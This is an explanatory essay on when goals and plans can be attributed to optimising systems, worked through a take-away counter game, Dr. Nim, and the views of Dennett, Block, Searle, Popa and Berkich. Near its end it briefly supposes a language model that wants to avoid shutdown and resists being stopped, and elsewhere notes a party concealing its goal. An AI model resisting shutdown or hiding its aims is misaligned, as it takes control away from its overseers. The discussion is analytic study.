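# Attributing goals and strategies to adversarial optimising systems

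## What is being asked when a machine seems to have a plan?

An optimising system is a machine or program that selects actions or designs by how well they score on some objective. It may do this by search (generating and comparing possibilities) or by training (adjusting the system based on its results), and many systems use both. When such a system competes with somebody, its behaviour often looks planned. For example, a chess program may seem to have laid a trap, or a pricing program may seem to punish a rival for a discount. Attributing goals and strategies to these systems means working out whether there was a plan and, if so, whose it was. Philosophers, game theorists and machine learning researchers have each studied parts of this problem. It also comes up in public disputes, from the chess computer Deep Blue's match against Garry Kasparov in 1997 to the 2026 investigations of language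 model agents.

Most of the difficulty already shows up in a very small game.

### One game, three programs

Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Ferguson's *Game Theory* opens with this game and solves it by working backwards from the end. A player who faces one, two or three counters takes them all and wins. A player who faces four has to leave one, two or three, and so loses. A player who faces five, six or seven can win by leaving four. The pattern repeats, so perfect play means leaving the opponent a multiple of four. From 21 the only winning move is to take one, and after that the winner answers one with three, two with two and three with one.

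Now suppose that three programs play this game, each moving first.

The designer of the rule program has read Ferguson. The program's single instruction is to divide the number of counters by four and take the remainder. This doesn't require a computer. Dr. Nim, a 1966 plastic toy invented by John Thomas Godfrey, plays a close relative of the game with 15 marbles. The player who drops the last marble loses, so the numbers to leave are 13, 9, 5 and 1. Brandeis University's *The Amazing Dr. Nim* explains that a row of three flippers tracks the remainder when the number of marbles is divided by four, but does not record how many marbles are left.

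The search program contains the rules of the game and an instruction to choose a move that wins, but nothing in it sets the number four as a target. Before each move, the program works through the game tree, the branching diagram of every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. A game starting with 21 counters can run in 223,317 different ways, few enough for a computer to check easily, but Ferguson gives a labelling procedure that needs far less work. The procedure first labels the empty table "lost" for the player to move. It then labels "won" any position from which some move reaches a lost one, and "lost" any position from which every move reaches a won one. It repeats this step until no new labels appear. The lost positions are the multiples of four.

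The table program starts with no strategy. Its designer relies on training by reward, also known as reinforcement learning: the program tries moves, receives a number that depends on the outcome, and shifts towards moves that have led to higher numbers. CS50's *Nim*, a programming project from a Harvard course, has students build a program of this kind, which plays itself 10,000 times at a version with several piles. For the counter game the table needs 60 entries, one for each combination of counters left and counters taken, all starting at zero. A winning move earns +1, a losing one −1, and a move after which the game goes on earns nothing straight away. After a move the program revises the entry:

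Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (new estimate − old estimate)

Here s is the position, a is the move and Q(s, a) is the table entry, which holds the old estimate. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the best value currently in the table for later play, and α is a fraction that sets how far one result can shift the entry. With α at one half, the entry for taking the last three counters goes from 0 to 0.5 after the first such win and to 0.75 after the second. Entries near the end of the game settle first, and their values then spread back to entries for earlier moves.

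A machine can seem to have a plan without being a computer. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes a noughts and crosses machine made of 287 matchboxes, one for each position, filled with coloured beads that stood for moves. The operator shook the box for the current position and played the move shown by the bead that rolled to the front. After a defeat, he removed the beads he had played, and after a good result he added more of the same colours.

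Suppose the table program has trained long enough to get its table right. From any number of counters that is not a multiple of four, exactly one move wins, so the three programs make the same moves against the same opponent in every game. An observer could not tell them apart by their moves, however many games they watched. The observer would have to look inside the programs, time them, or change the rules and see which still won.

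Two terms help here. The specification is what the designer gives the system: the objective, the rules, the training data and any instructions. The policy is the rule, explicit or learned, that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities of actions. The three programs have different specifications and, in every position they meet, the same policy. (A table with nonsense in its entries for 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 counters would do equally well, because a program that moves first and plays correctly never faces those positions.)

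In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained programs to play Nim with several heaps. Like AlphaZero, the programs combined a neural network with search and learned by playing themselves. They played well on very small boards, but as the boards grew, they did no more than memorise the positions that came up often. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish "champion" from "expert" mastery, since a program can win often without having learned large parts of the game.

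The same difficulty arises with people. *Experience and insight in the Race game* (Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov, 2010) reports on 72 people who raced a marker to position 15 in steps of one to three, which is the counter game in another form. On the first move of the first round, 59 percent of them made an error, little better than the 66 percent expected from random choice. In the twentieth and last round, they made one error in 145 moves from winning positions. By then their play was almost as regular as Dr. Nim's, but the paper notes that "Choice alone cannot tell precisely whether the subject has understood the strategy."

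Their mistakes were more informative. Over the whole session, the error rate was 33 percent early in the game, 21 percent in the middle and 5 percent nearer the end. Gneezy and his co-authors read this as a sign that people reasoned backwards from the finish. That is probably right, but the error rates alone can't establish it, because a table trained by reward also gets the end of the game right first, without reasoning. Better evidence comes from another 16 subjects who thought aloud as they played. Their comments show them realising that position 11 was lost and then working back from there.

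### Where an apparent plan can come from

An apparent plan in an optimising system can have one of four sources. The designer may have written it in. The system may have found it by optimising the specification. It may serve a learned goal, which is an objective that the system acquired in training and that differs from the specification. Or there may be no plan, and what looks like one is due to a fault, chance or the interaction of the parties.

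The rule program is a clear case of a plan that the designer wrote in. One of Dr. Nim's weaknesses was also designed in. Godfrey gave the toy an extra flipper, the "equalizer", which stops it from making the correct first move of two marbles and so gives the human a chance. The booklet credits Dr. Nim for Godfrey's choice, calling the toy a "true gentleman".

Both the search program and the table program found their play by optimising a specification. Their designers defined what counts as winning but not how to achieve it. The search program does its optimising during the game and the table program did it beforehand, but this makes little difference to where the plan came from.

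A learned goal that departs from the specification is harder to illustrate with a table of 60 numbers, but a large neural network could have one. If it learned the counter game from the same reward, it might learn the goal of taking the last counter. It might equally learn the goal of leaving multiples of four, which nobody asked for but which wins every time under these rules. The designer would have no reason to notice the difference until some change made the two goals lead to different moves.

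Some moves that look planned have no plan behind them. If a flipper sticks or two marbles drop at once, Dr. Nim can make a move that an imaginative opponent could take for a sacrifice. Chance is a good explanation for a single clever move, but a weaker one for a whole game of them. Against somebody who always takes one counter, a player who moves at random will play a perfect game from 21 counters about once in 729 tries.

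Interaction between players is easier to overlook as a source of apparent plans. Suppose a program always removes two counters, or the last one if only one is left, and moves first against a person with the same habit. Starting from 21 counters, the program leaves 19, 15, 11, 7 and 3 after its turns, then takes the last counter and wins. The pile falls by four between the program's turns because each player takes two, but somebody who has heard that the secret of the game lies in steps of four might well see a scheme in those numbers.

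### Four questions in one

"Did it plan that?" runs together at least four questions, and the three programs give different answers to them.

One question is whether there is a plan. The search program works out lines of play to the end of the game, so it contains something much like a plan while it runs. Dr. Nim contains only plastic parts that respond to a remainder. Whether to call that a plan is partly a matter of words, but people readily describe the toy as if it had one. Brandeis University's page explains the whole mechanism, yet it describes the toy, in a losing position, as dropping one marble "in the hope that you don't know the strategy". According to the hobbyist site Evil Mad Scientist, the toy's manual included the question of whether Dr. Nim can think, and adults who came across the toy on holiday wanted to know how it could possibly "know" how many marbles to take.

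Where the goal came from is a separate question. The designer supplied it in all three cases. The search program contains the goal as a test for a won game, and the table program was given it as a reward during training. For the rule program, the designer used the goal to work out the rule but did not include the goal itself in the program.

The designer of the rule program chose the move "take one from 21", but the designers of the other two programs may never have heard of the multiples of four and could lose to their own programs. So a machine can discover a move itself without having a goal of its own. Arguments about whose plan it was often confuse discovering a move with having a goal.

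The origin of the moves is particularly hard to settle for a language model agent, which is a neural network trained to predict text and set up so that its output takes effect as actions such as game moves, messages or commands. Part of the agent's specification is ordinary prose. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a one-pile game like this one to its agents in a few lines that give a role, a limit on how many items to take, and the task of choosing a number. In one of its methods, the model then restates the game, writes out a general winning strategy and puts that strategy into a refined prompt. The agent therefore follows an instruction that the model itself wrote, quite possibly from a solution published long ago.

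*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised the rules of Nim in three ways. The strongest models still played at or near the optimum, and summaries of most models' reasoning usually mentioned Nim by name. As the paper points out, a model that has identified the game may draw on a memorised strategy, so good play doesn't show that it worked out the moves by reasoning. Under one disguise, GPT-5.4 named Nim in only 75.7 percent of the summaries and GLM-5.2 in only 71.3 percent, yet both played nearly as well as ever. This is some evidence of reasoning, but a summary that omits the name is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the game.

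The remaining question is whether any of the three programs predicted the opponent's reactions. The search program goes through all the possible replies but doesn't predict which will come. The replies the table program met in training were its own. As Gneezy and colleagues stress, the behaviour of others is not important to a player who holds a winning position, so none of the three needs information about its opponent. A beaten opponent who says "it lured me into taking two" is therefore wrong about all of them. A forecast could help only in a lost position, where every move loses to a perfect reply and the program can win only if the opponent makes a mistake. Dr. Nim drops a single marble in that position whoever is playing.

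### What an opponent adds

The counter game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses. Game theorists describe play in such games with a few terms that don't refer to minds. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the other player. Against somebody who always takes two, always taking two is a best response from 21, so a program's winning record may show only that its strategy works against that opponent. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Two players who leave a multiple of four whenever they can are in equilibrium, even though the second player always loses. The definition doesn't require either player to have worked anything out, and a system can reach an equilibrium by calculation, training or copying.

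In the counter game, secrecy gives no advantage, because the player with the winning position could read the strategy aloud and still win. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose next throw is predictable will lose, so the safe course is a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities (here one third each). The player may then have a good reason for the policy but none for throwing paper on a particular turn. When goals are private, a party whose aim the other side would resist may also do better by acting as if it had a different one. The observer is then inferring a goal from behaviour that the goal itself gives the party a reason to distort. A party with nothing to hide may behave in the same way, so suspicion alone does little to establish whether a party is concealing its goal.

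Each side also changes what the other does. Michie noted that a machine learning against an expert, or against anyone who plays in a fixed style, needs to explore only a restricted part of the game tree. The contents of the matchboxes therefore depend on the opponent, and a habit in the machine's play may come partly from how the opponent played.

Beliefs about an opponent's plan also affect how people play. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016) had people play against a computer that they had programmed to depart often, at the start of the game, from the strategy that backward reasoning recommends. The participants knew that the computer was still optimising against some belief about their later moves. As a group, they tended to respond as if it had passed up one prize to pursue a larger one, and they chose their next moves to counter that ambition. This was a sensible guess given what they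 knew, but they had inferred the ambition from departures that the experimenters had put there.

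## When is it justified to describe a system by beliefs and goals?

People who play against a machine readily assume it has a goal, as the participants in Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge's experiment did. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that describing a machine by beliefs and goals is justified when it helps predict what the machine will do, even if nobody has proved that the machine has an inner life.

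### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. He described three approaches, which he called stances.

The physical stance predicts a machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. A person could in principle trace the effects of a move through every circuit to the machine's reply, but in practice there are far too many variables. People therefore mostly keep this stance for breakdowns, where a single fact is enough to predict the result, such as that the computer isn't plugged in. Because the physical stance doesn't depend on any assumption about what the machine is for, it is normally the only stance that can predict a malfunction.

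Someone taking the design stance predicts a system's behaviour from what its designer built it to do. With a chess program, for example, they can follow its instructions to work out its next move. They can consider large parts, such as a routine that tests the consequences of moves, or small ones, such as transistors, and only have to assume that each part does its job. If a part breaks, the prediction fails. The stance also becomes impractical when a program grows too complex, and Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way.

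The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The human player works out the best move for the machine, given its goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules and the information it has. This assumes that the machine is working as designed and that the design is good enough to find the best move, so a fault or a weakness in the program will spoil the prediction. The predictor also has to decide what information the machine has about its opponent. Dennett's forecast depended on whether he thought the computer had information that he could not see four moves ahead. If it had none, he would be wrong to expect a trap designed to exploit that limit.

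The same person can use all three stances without contradiction, taking the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve the program and the physical stance to repair the machine. In 1971 Dennett left aside whether the computer really has beliefs, since the predictions are the same either way. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he held that having beliefs is just being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. By that standard even a thermostat has a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold.

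To predict a system's behaviour with the intentional stance, we first have to guess its goal, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal beliefs and desires separately. If a man is standing under a tree, we can infer that he believes it is raining only if he also wants to stay dry. For living things, Dennett based the guess on natural selection, which favours creatures that pursue survival and reproduction. For a chess computer, we can usually infer the goal safely from the rules of chess, but not if the designer wanted the program to lose to children. The same problem arises with Dr. Nim and its equalizer. A player who assumes that such a machine is trying to win will interpret its losing moves as blunders, or perhaps as very deep sacrifices. Dennett noticed that when a prediction fails, people first change their minds about what the other party knows or wants, and only later doubt that it is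 rational. They can therefore go on believing in a suspected plan for a long time, because they can always explain a failed attack as a feint.

Even with the right goal, the intentional stance may be little help in predicting the next move. Dennett (1991) estimated in *Real Patterns* that in chess it can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal moves. A typical middlegame position has about 35, so three or four would remain, and someone choosing at random among three has one chance in 59,049 of predicting ten moves in a row. An opponent stronger than the predictor is even harder to predict, because finding its best move takes skill the predictor doesn't have. But the predictor may be almost certain that the opponent will win. In the counter game, someone who has never noticed that multiples of four matter can safely bet on a perfect player that moves first from 21. Winning such a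 bet is evidence about the machine's goal and skill, but much weaker evidence that the machine had planned the particular moves it won with.

### The queen that came out early

Dennett uses an example from a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But the program contained no rule or statement to that effect. The habit emerged from other processes, which had their own explicit instructions and data.

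Dennett was arguing against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the head. Fodor replied by distinguishing the data a program uses from the rules it follows. A program has to store the position of the pieces explicitly, but a rule can be part of how the program operates without being stored as a statement. This distinction probably defends Fodor's theory against the example, but it doesn't affect the practical point that the opponent could predict the program would bring its queen out early without knowing anything about the code.

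Failing to find an instruction for a suspected plan in a program's code does not show that the behaviour was a coincidence. A reliable habit also does not show that anyone chose it. Suppose a rival chess program scored positions partly by counting the squares its pieces attacked. A queen attacks more squares than any other piece, so bringing her out would raise the score, and the program would do it repeatedly. The designer would have chosen the scoring rule, perhaps without thinking about the queen, and the habit would have resulted from the program optimising its score.

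The habit was also bad chess, which is a problem for a stance based on assuming good design. The opponent allowed for it by imagining a sensible player with one odd belief. This works for one or two flaws, but as the exceptions increase, the predictor relies less on the assumption of rationality and, as Dennett observed, ends up taking the design stance.

### When a pattern is really there

Dennett proposed a test of whether a pattern is really present in data, in response to the worry that anybody can read a plan into anything if predictions are allowed exceptions. He used one program to print six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, which gives five black bars, and added varying amounts of random noise. A message that lists every dot in a frame takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A message that describes the bars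 and then lists the exceptions may be shorter. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has noticed the pattern.

A standard formula from information theory shows how noise wears the pattern away. If each dot has a probability p of being the wrong colour, the best code for the exceptions needs, on average, about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

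This comes to 73 bits when 1 percent of the dots are wrong, 422 at 10 percent and 730 at 25 percent. Describing the bars takes a few more bits, but there is still a saving. At 50 percent the formula gives the full 900, so there is no saving. This is why the last of Dennett's frames looks like pure noise, although the program that made it was drawing bars. Similarly, a program can contain its designer's scheme without showing any pattern in its play that an opponent could detect.

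A description in terms of beliefs and goals is also a kind of compression. To show how much it can compress, Dennett used the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell turns on or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, keeps its current state if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off or stays off. These rules fully determine what the grid does, so anyone taking the physical stance can predict it perfectly. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing pattern with such a computer inside would need about ten trillion cells, enough to fill a screen three kilometres across.

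To predict the next chess move from the physics alone, an observer would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. An observer who realised that the pattern of cells was playing chess could look for White's best move instead. This would sometimes give the wrong prediction, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break it, but it would save an enormous amount of work. The observer knows all the physics from the start and still has a good reason to talk about chess, so on this view, finding out how a machine works doesn't refute a description of it in terms of goals.

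Dr. Nim comes out differently. The rule about remainders is short and predicts its moves, whereas "it wants to win" leaves the observer to work out how to win and gets the equalizer wrong. Whether talk of goals is justified therefore depends on the alternatives that the observer has. (Researchers have since built numerical measures of goal-directedness on comparisons of this kind.)

### Two good descriptions of one player

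Sometimes two descriptions of a system's beliefs and goals predict its behaviour equally well. Dennett imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman, Ella. Both accounts predict her behaviour reliably over the years, and each observer treats the failures as noise. They may still disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself, with Brown predicting that she will and Jones that she won't. If she does, Brown was right that time, but Jones may have been right on other occasions, and there may be no pattern in the results that either could use to improve. Dennett concluded that there might then be no deeper fact that makes one account the true one.

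He thought some accounts were better than others. Some can be maintained only by adding stranger and stranger beliefs, as when a defender insists that Ella mistook the bullets in the gun for foil-wrapped chocolates. Somebody who claims that a machine planned its every move, including its mistakes, must similarly credit it with strange beliefs.

Suppose a chess program leaves a pawn undefended, and the opponent takes it but loses a queen ten moves later. One spectator thinks the pawn was bait. Another thinks the program values pawns little and active pieces highly, and that the chance to win the queen turned up later. If both descriptions predict the program's other games equally well, on Dennett's view there may be no fact about its beliefs and desires that settles whether the pawn was bait.

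But people who argue about whose plan it was often want to know something more definite, such as whether a programmer entered the pawn move in advance, or whether the search had already reached the loss of the queen when the program gave up the pawn. Someone could find this out, at least in principle, by examining the program, its records and its history, and would then be taking the design stance. Dennett's argument that there may be no deeper fact applies to rival interpretations of beliefs and desires, so it doesn't remove the need to examine the program.

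His dot frames help show why. In a second set of frames, he produced much the same bars by a different process, which scattered black dots around five centres and then repeatedly picked a window of three dots and gave all three the colour of the majority. Some edges ended up a dot out of place, so a careful observer could tell the two processes apart. Dennett thought it could be rational to ignore this difference and use the simplest description. That is good advice for predicting the dots, but not for finding out how the bars were produced.

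A footnote in *Real Patterns* raises a related problem about faults. Two people might agree exactly on what a machine will do and still disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett's view is that the question of which machine it really is has no answer. With an engineered system there is often more to go on, because the designer's specification provides a standard for calling an output an error. (It is a separate matter whether a purpose that comes from the designer, which philosophers call derived intentionality, can also be the machine's own.)

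### Block's table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no amount of observed behaviour can settle whether a system is intelligent. He argued that two systems could behave alike whatever anyone did to them, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because they process information differently.

Block's example is a machine that can pass for a person in a typed conversation of limited length. Its programmers write down, in advance, every sensible conversation that would fit within that length. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. The replies may be witty and perceptive, but the machine only matches strings of letters. Block concluded that the replies showed only the programmers' intelligence.

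One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. If the judge had only 20 possible remarks at each of 40 turns, the table would need more than 10⁵² entries, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. This doesn't refute Block, because his argument is about what intelligence is and only requires that the machine be possible. The reply is more useful for judging a real system. If the system copes with far more situations than a table could hold, it must be working out at least some of its responses. We can't draw that conclusion in a small game such as the counter game, where the table needs only 60 entries.

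Another reply to Block accepts that his machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to how it uses language. On this view, the machine is like a man who courts somebody with lines of poetry that a friend whispers to him. He only repeats what he is told to say, and nobody needs a theory of his brain to see that. The comparison helps decide whose words they are, but it is less successful against Block, because a listener who can't hear the friend can't tell from the suitor's excellent words that they aren't his own. In Block's machine the friend's work is stored inside, so finding it still requires examining the internal processing.

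However, Block's argument shouldn't be used against a machine just because it seems to work differently from a person. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, Dennett argued that there was not yet any evidence that Kasparov's means were so very unlike Deep Blue's, because nobody, including Kasparov, knew how Kasparov's brain chose moves. This is a little too strong, since Dennett himself recounts that expert players remember positions from real games very accurately but do much worse when the same pieces stand at random, and a computer's memory would store both equally well. His warning is still fair, because Block's example shows at most that some ways of producing clever behaviour don't count as intelligence, not that the human way is the only one that does.

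Block and Dennett disagree less about evidence than one might expect. Block's table is an intentional system by Dennett's 1971 definition, since treating it as a rational speaker predicts it well. But Dennett also wrote that the success of such predictions neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular account of a system's inner design. He compared using words like "message" and "command" in a theory to taking out a loan of intelligence, which the theorist must eventually repay by explaining the mechanism. For Block's machine, that explanation consists of a very large table and the people who wrote it. If the machine flatters the judge in the first minute and asks for a favour in the tenth, the programmers planned that sequence. The same conversation would have a different source if training had filled the table, as in the counter game.

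### Familiar games and new ones

A description may fit everything a system has done so far and still fail when circumstances change. A participant in an online discussion of the stance among people who work on AI safety raised this as an objection to relying on it. People who argue that AI might cause human extinction are predicting that a system will do something it has never done before. The stance may have led to good predictions in every situation so far, but none of those situations involved extinction, so its success may not carry over. The participant thought that such arguments needed other support, such as details of the system's mechanism, trends in the evidence or an analysis of what training tends to produce.

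Another participant replied that one can require the description to hold in new situations too, and add assumptions about how the system works that give a reason to expect this. The intentional stance would still explain what people mean by calling something an agent. This seems right as a defence of the concept, but most of the objection still stands, because the added assumptions are what justify predictions about new situations.

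How severely a new situation tests a description in terms of beliefs and goals depends on what is new. Chess games regularly reach positions new to both players, and the intentional stance still works because the goal and the rules stay the same. A change to the rules or the surroundings is a harder test. Dennett asked his readers to imagine a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. As long as nobody moves the bar, "it wants the food" and "it has learned a sequence of movements" predict the same behaviour. If somebody moves the bar an inch further away, a mouse repeating the learned sequence would miss it, whereas a mouse that wants food should take a fifth step. Dennett expected the fifth step, as most people would, but that expectation relies on what they already know about mice. With an unfamiliar machine, somebody has to change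 the conditions and observe what it does.

Language models are unfamiliar in this sense. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a 2024 essay written when GPT-4 was the most capable model available, argues that the intentional stance is the best tool for explaining them, because developers train models to find solutions instead of programming the solutions in, and because people get more useful answers by treating a model as a conversation partner than by thinking about its hardware. The essay also argues that the models' output is practically indistinguishable from human writing. This is a weaker reason, since two writers can produce equally fluent text and still behave quite differently in unusual situations.

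Readers of the essay raised a similar doubt in the comments. One pointed out that people use the word "want" for both thermostats and humans without expecting a thermostat to make long-term plans. They already have separate expectations for each, and would have to learn another set for language models. Another reader said the stance fails when models hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts. A single known weakness needn't be a serious problem, because an opponent can allow for it, as the queen example shows, but unexpected gaps are much more damaging to prediction.

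The essay also offers more than one candidate for a language model's goal. It says that the goal depends on the assigned task, that in a broader sense the goal is to model text, and that under certain prompts models express a desire not to be shut down. If a user tells a model to stop halfway through a long task, a model whose only goal is to complete the task has a reason to carry on. A model whose goal is to avoid being shut down has a reason to resist even if the task is finished. A model whose goal is to model text will produce whatever usually follows such an instruction in its training text, which could be obedience or a rebellion like those in science fiction. In an ordinary conversation, all three goals could lead to the same helpful answer.

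## Is a goal set by the designer also the machine's own?

A chess program plays for checkmate because somebody wanted a program that would. One could say that the program has a goal, or that only the programmer has one and the program carries it out. The second view has serious defenders. It doesn't imply that every move was really the programmer's, though people who hold it sometimes conclude that it does.

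### The case that machines only borrow their purposes

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something or directed at something, as a belief is about the weather or a wish is directed at a cup of coffee. Words and maps have intentionality too, but a map's is derived, meaning that it represents California, for example, only because people made it and read it that way. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, the philosopher John Searle holds that language likewise derives its meaning from the intrinsic intentionality of the mind or brain.

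Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running a program is never enough to produce intentionality. A person could carry out all the program's steps and still lack the understanding that enthusiasts attribute to the computer. He held that intentionality in people and animals comes from causal features of the brain, so creating it artificially would require duplicating those causal powers. On this view, a chess program has a desire to win at best in the way a map has meaning, which comes from the people who make and use it.

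Searle's argument does not support the claim that a goal supplied by a designer can't be the machine's own. His objection is to programs, so it would apply equally to a chess program that had come together by accident. It would not apply to a device with the causal powers of a brain, even if an engineer had designed it.

Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, allows that some AI systems have "minimal agency", which requires only that a system is distinct from its surroundings, acts in them by itself, and does so according to a goal or norm. Her example is a program that monitors people's mental health and learns to recognise warning signs. When the signs are ambiguous, it may err on the side of overestimating the risk of self-harm. The program can set sub-goals, but in Popa's view the overall goal of getting people to seek help belongs to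 those who designed and approved it. She argues that animals are different because their goals are survival and reproduction, which can be explained without referring to anyone's project.

Popa's main concern is responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", since nobody controls or can foresee what they will learn to do. One of his examples is a robot toy that learns to run around the apartment and injures a child. Popa replies that the gap appears only if we ignore human goals. The designers wanted the toy to entertain the child, and they should have made sure it did so safely. We can therefore hold them responsible, perhaps together with the institutions that certified the toy, even if nobody can follow the computation that led to the collision.

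This argument is persuasive about responsibility, but it doesn't settle whose plan it was. The designers' goals explain why the toy exists and why the collision was a failure, but not why the toy started running, which nobody had planned.

A more ambitious argument denies that machines can act at all. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) examines derived agency, the view that a machine's agency is at most an extension of its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. It considers a version that the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker published in 1981. Baker held that acting requires an intention, and that to intend something is to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it." She argued that this requires a first-person perspective, which no description of oneself can replace. Oedipus, for example, could demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he was talking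 about himself. Baker argued that a machine only applies rules to its input, and that no amount of third-person information adds up to a thought about oneself as "I". She concluded that computers can't lie or be malevolent, because both require intentions.

### A robot built to outlast its owner's sleep

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) answered the idea that a machine's purposes are borrowed from its designer with a thought experiment in which you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You can't count on your descendants to look after the capsule, and if you put it in a fixed installation, someone might decide to build a freeway there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and keep out of danger.

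Since you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may also have to compete with their robots for supplies and judge when an alliance is worthwhile. It will work out secondary goals, some of which may take a century or turn out to be foolish. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission. On the view that artefacts have only derived intentionality, none of this is real deciding or planning.

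Dennett replied that people are in the same position as the robot. He borrowed the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection shaped us because our ancestors' bodies and brains were good at passing on genes, yet we can ignore that purpose and choose others. If a goal isn't really ours when it comes from outside us, then people have no goals of their own either. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled being surprised that philosophers dismissed or ignored this suggestion, since the biology behind it was not controversial.

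The comparison is imperfect, as Dennett acknowledged, because natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. A human designer can write down what she wants and object when the robot does something else, whereas genes have no intentions that contraception could violate. The thought experiment shows that an outside origin doesn't by itself prevent a goal from being the robot's own, but not that the robot is conscious or has the causal powers Searle thought necessary.

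Dennett's position also has a drawback, which he illustrated with a vending machine. The machine accepts American quarters, and somebody moves it to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal. Nothing inside the machine changes, but if the new owner chose it to detect balboas, an American quarter now counts as a fake. What the machine's "accept" state means depends on what people selected the machine to do. Dennett thought that what human mental states mean depends in the same way on natural selection.

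Those who say that a machine's purposes are only borrowed must either say the same about people or explain what makes machines different, apart from having a designer. Dennett must accept, as he did in Ella's case, that there may be no fact about what a machine or a person really wants.

The philosopher Fred Dretske suggested a compromise in which a machine could acquire purposes of its own through learning but couldn't have them when it was first created. On this view, the table program from the counter game would have a better claim to a goal of its own than the rule program. Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between learning and performing, and wondered whether a whistle blows when practice ends. Trained programs often do have such a line, because the developer stops the training and fixes the numbers. But it would be strange if a goal became the program's own at the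 moment the developer decided to stop training it.

### What Berkich grants and what he denies

Berkich argues that intentions don't require Baker's first-person perspective, and he doesn't try to show that a machine could have one. According to the philosopher Donald Davidson, someone acts with an intention if they have a favourable attitude towards some result, they believe the action will bring it about, and this attitude and belief cause the action in the right way. The last condition rules out lucky accidents. Suppose Smith wants to go to England and boards a plane marked "London". The plane is bound for London, Ontario, and Smith reaches England only because a hijacker secretly diverts it there.

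This account doesn't require the agent to think "I shall do it." Berkich remarks that a caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing might not escape the sabre-toothed tiger. Baker later allowed that a dog can reason from its own point of view without having a concept of itself: it wants the bone, the bone is over there, so it digs there.

Berkich also thinks Baker's idea of programming was too narrow, because it makes every machine out to be like a wind-up toy car that follows a route cut into a plastic disk. If the car had a sensor and could cut new notches in the disk when it met an obstacle, the maker would no longer determine the route. Programs can also learn by trial and error, develop through mutation and selection, or write other programs. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity received their destinations from mission control, but they mapped the ground and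 compared possible routes themselves.

He calls this the crudest sort of intention-forming, and he accepts that somebody still has to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires in the required sense. He also agrees with the sceptics that nobody should yet claim that there is something it is like to be a robot. These large concessions do not undermine his main point. Popa could accept most of what he says about the rovers, since people chose the rovers' destinations and the rovers worked out how to get there. Likewise, the designer of the search program in the counter game chose its goal, and the program beats its opponent with moves that the designer may never have considered.

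### Reversing the counter game

Whether or not a machine's goal is borrowed from its designer, we can find out what its behaviour depends on. In a counterfactual test, we change the objective, the rules or the opponent and check whether the behaviour changes as a hypothesis about its source predicts. The three programs in the counter game made the same moves in every game, but a small change to the rules makes them play differently.

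Suppose that whoever takes the last counter now loses. The numbers to leave are then one more than a multiple of four: 17, 13, 9, 5 and 1. So is 21, which means the player who moves first starts from a lost position. Suppose the opponent moves first, takes two counters and leaves 19.

Somebody has changed the search program's test for a won game, so the program searches the new game tree and takes two, leaving 17, from which it can force a win. The rule program still divides 19 by four, gets a remainder of three, and takes three. This leaves 16, and a good opponent will take three and leave 13. If a weaker opponent lets the rule program move with two counters left, it will take both and lose, although taking one would have won.

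If its training is over, the table program makes the same mistakes. If the training continues, it will eventually stop making them. Suppose that the entry for taking the last three counters has reached 1. That move now earns −1, so with α at one half the entry falls to 0 after the first loss, then to −0.5 and −0.75. But the correct move from three counters is to take two, which always lost under the old rule, so its entry may be close to −1 and still look worse. The program may keep taking all three for some time, unless it happens to try the other move. (Designers usually have such programs make some random moves during training for this reason.)

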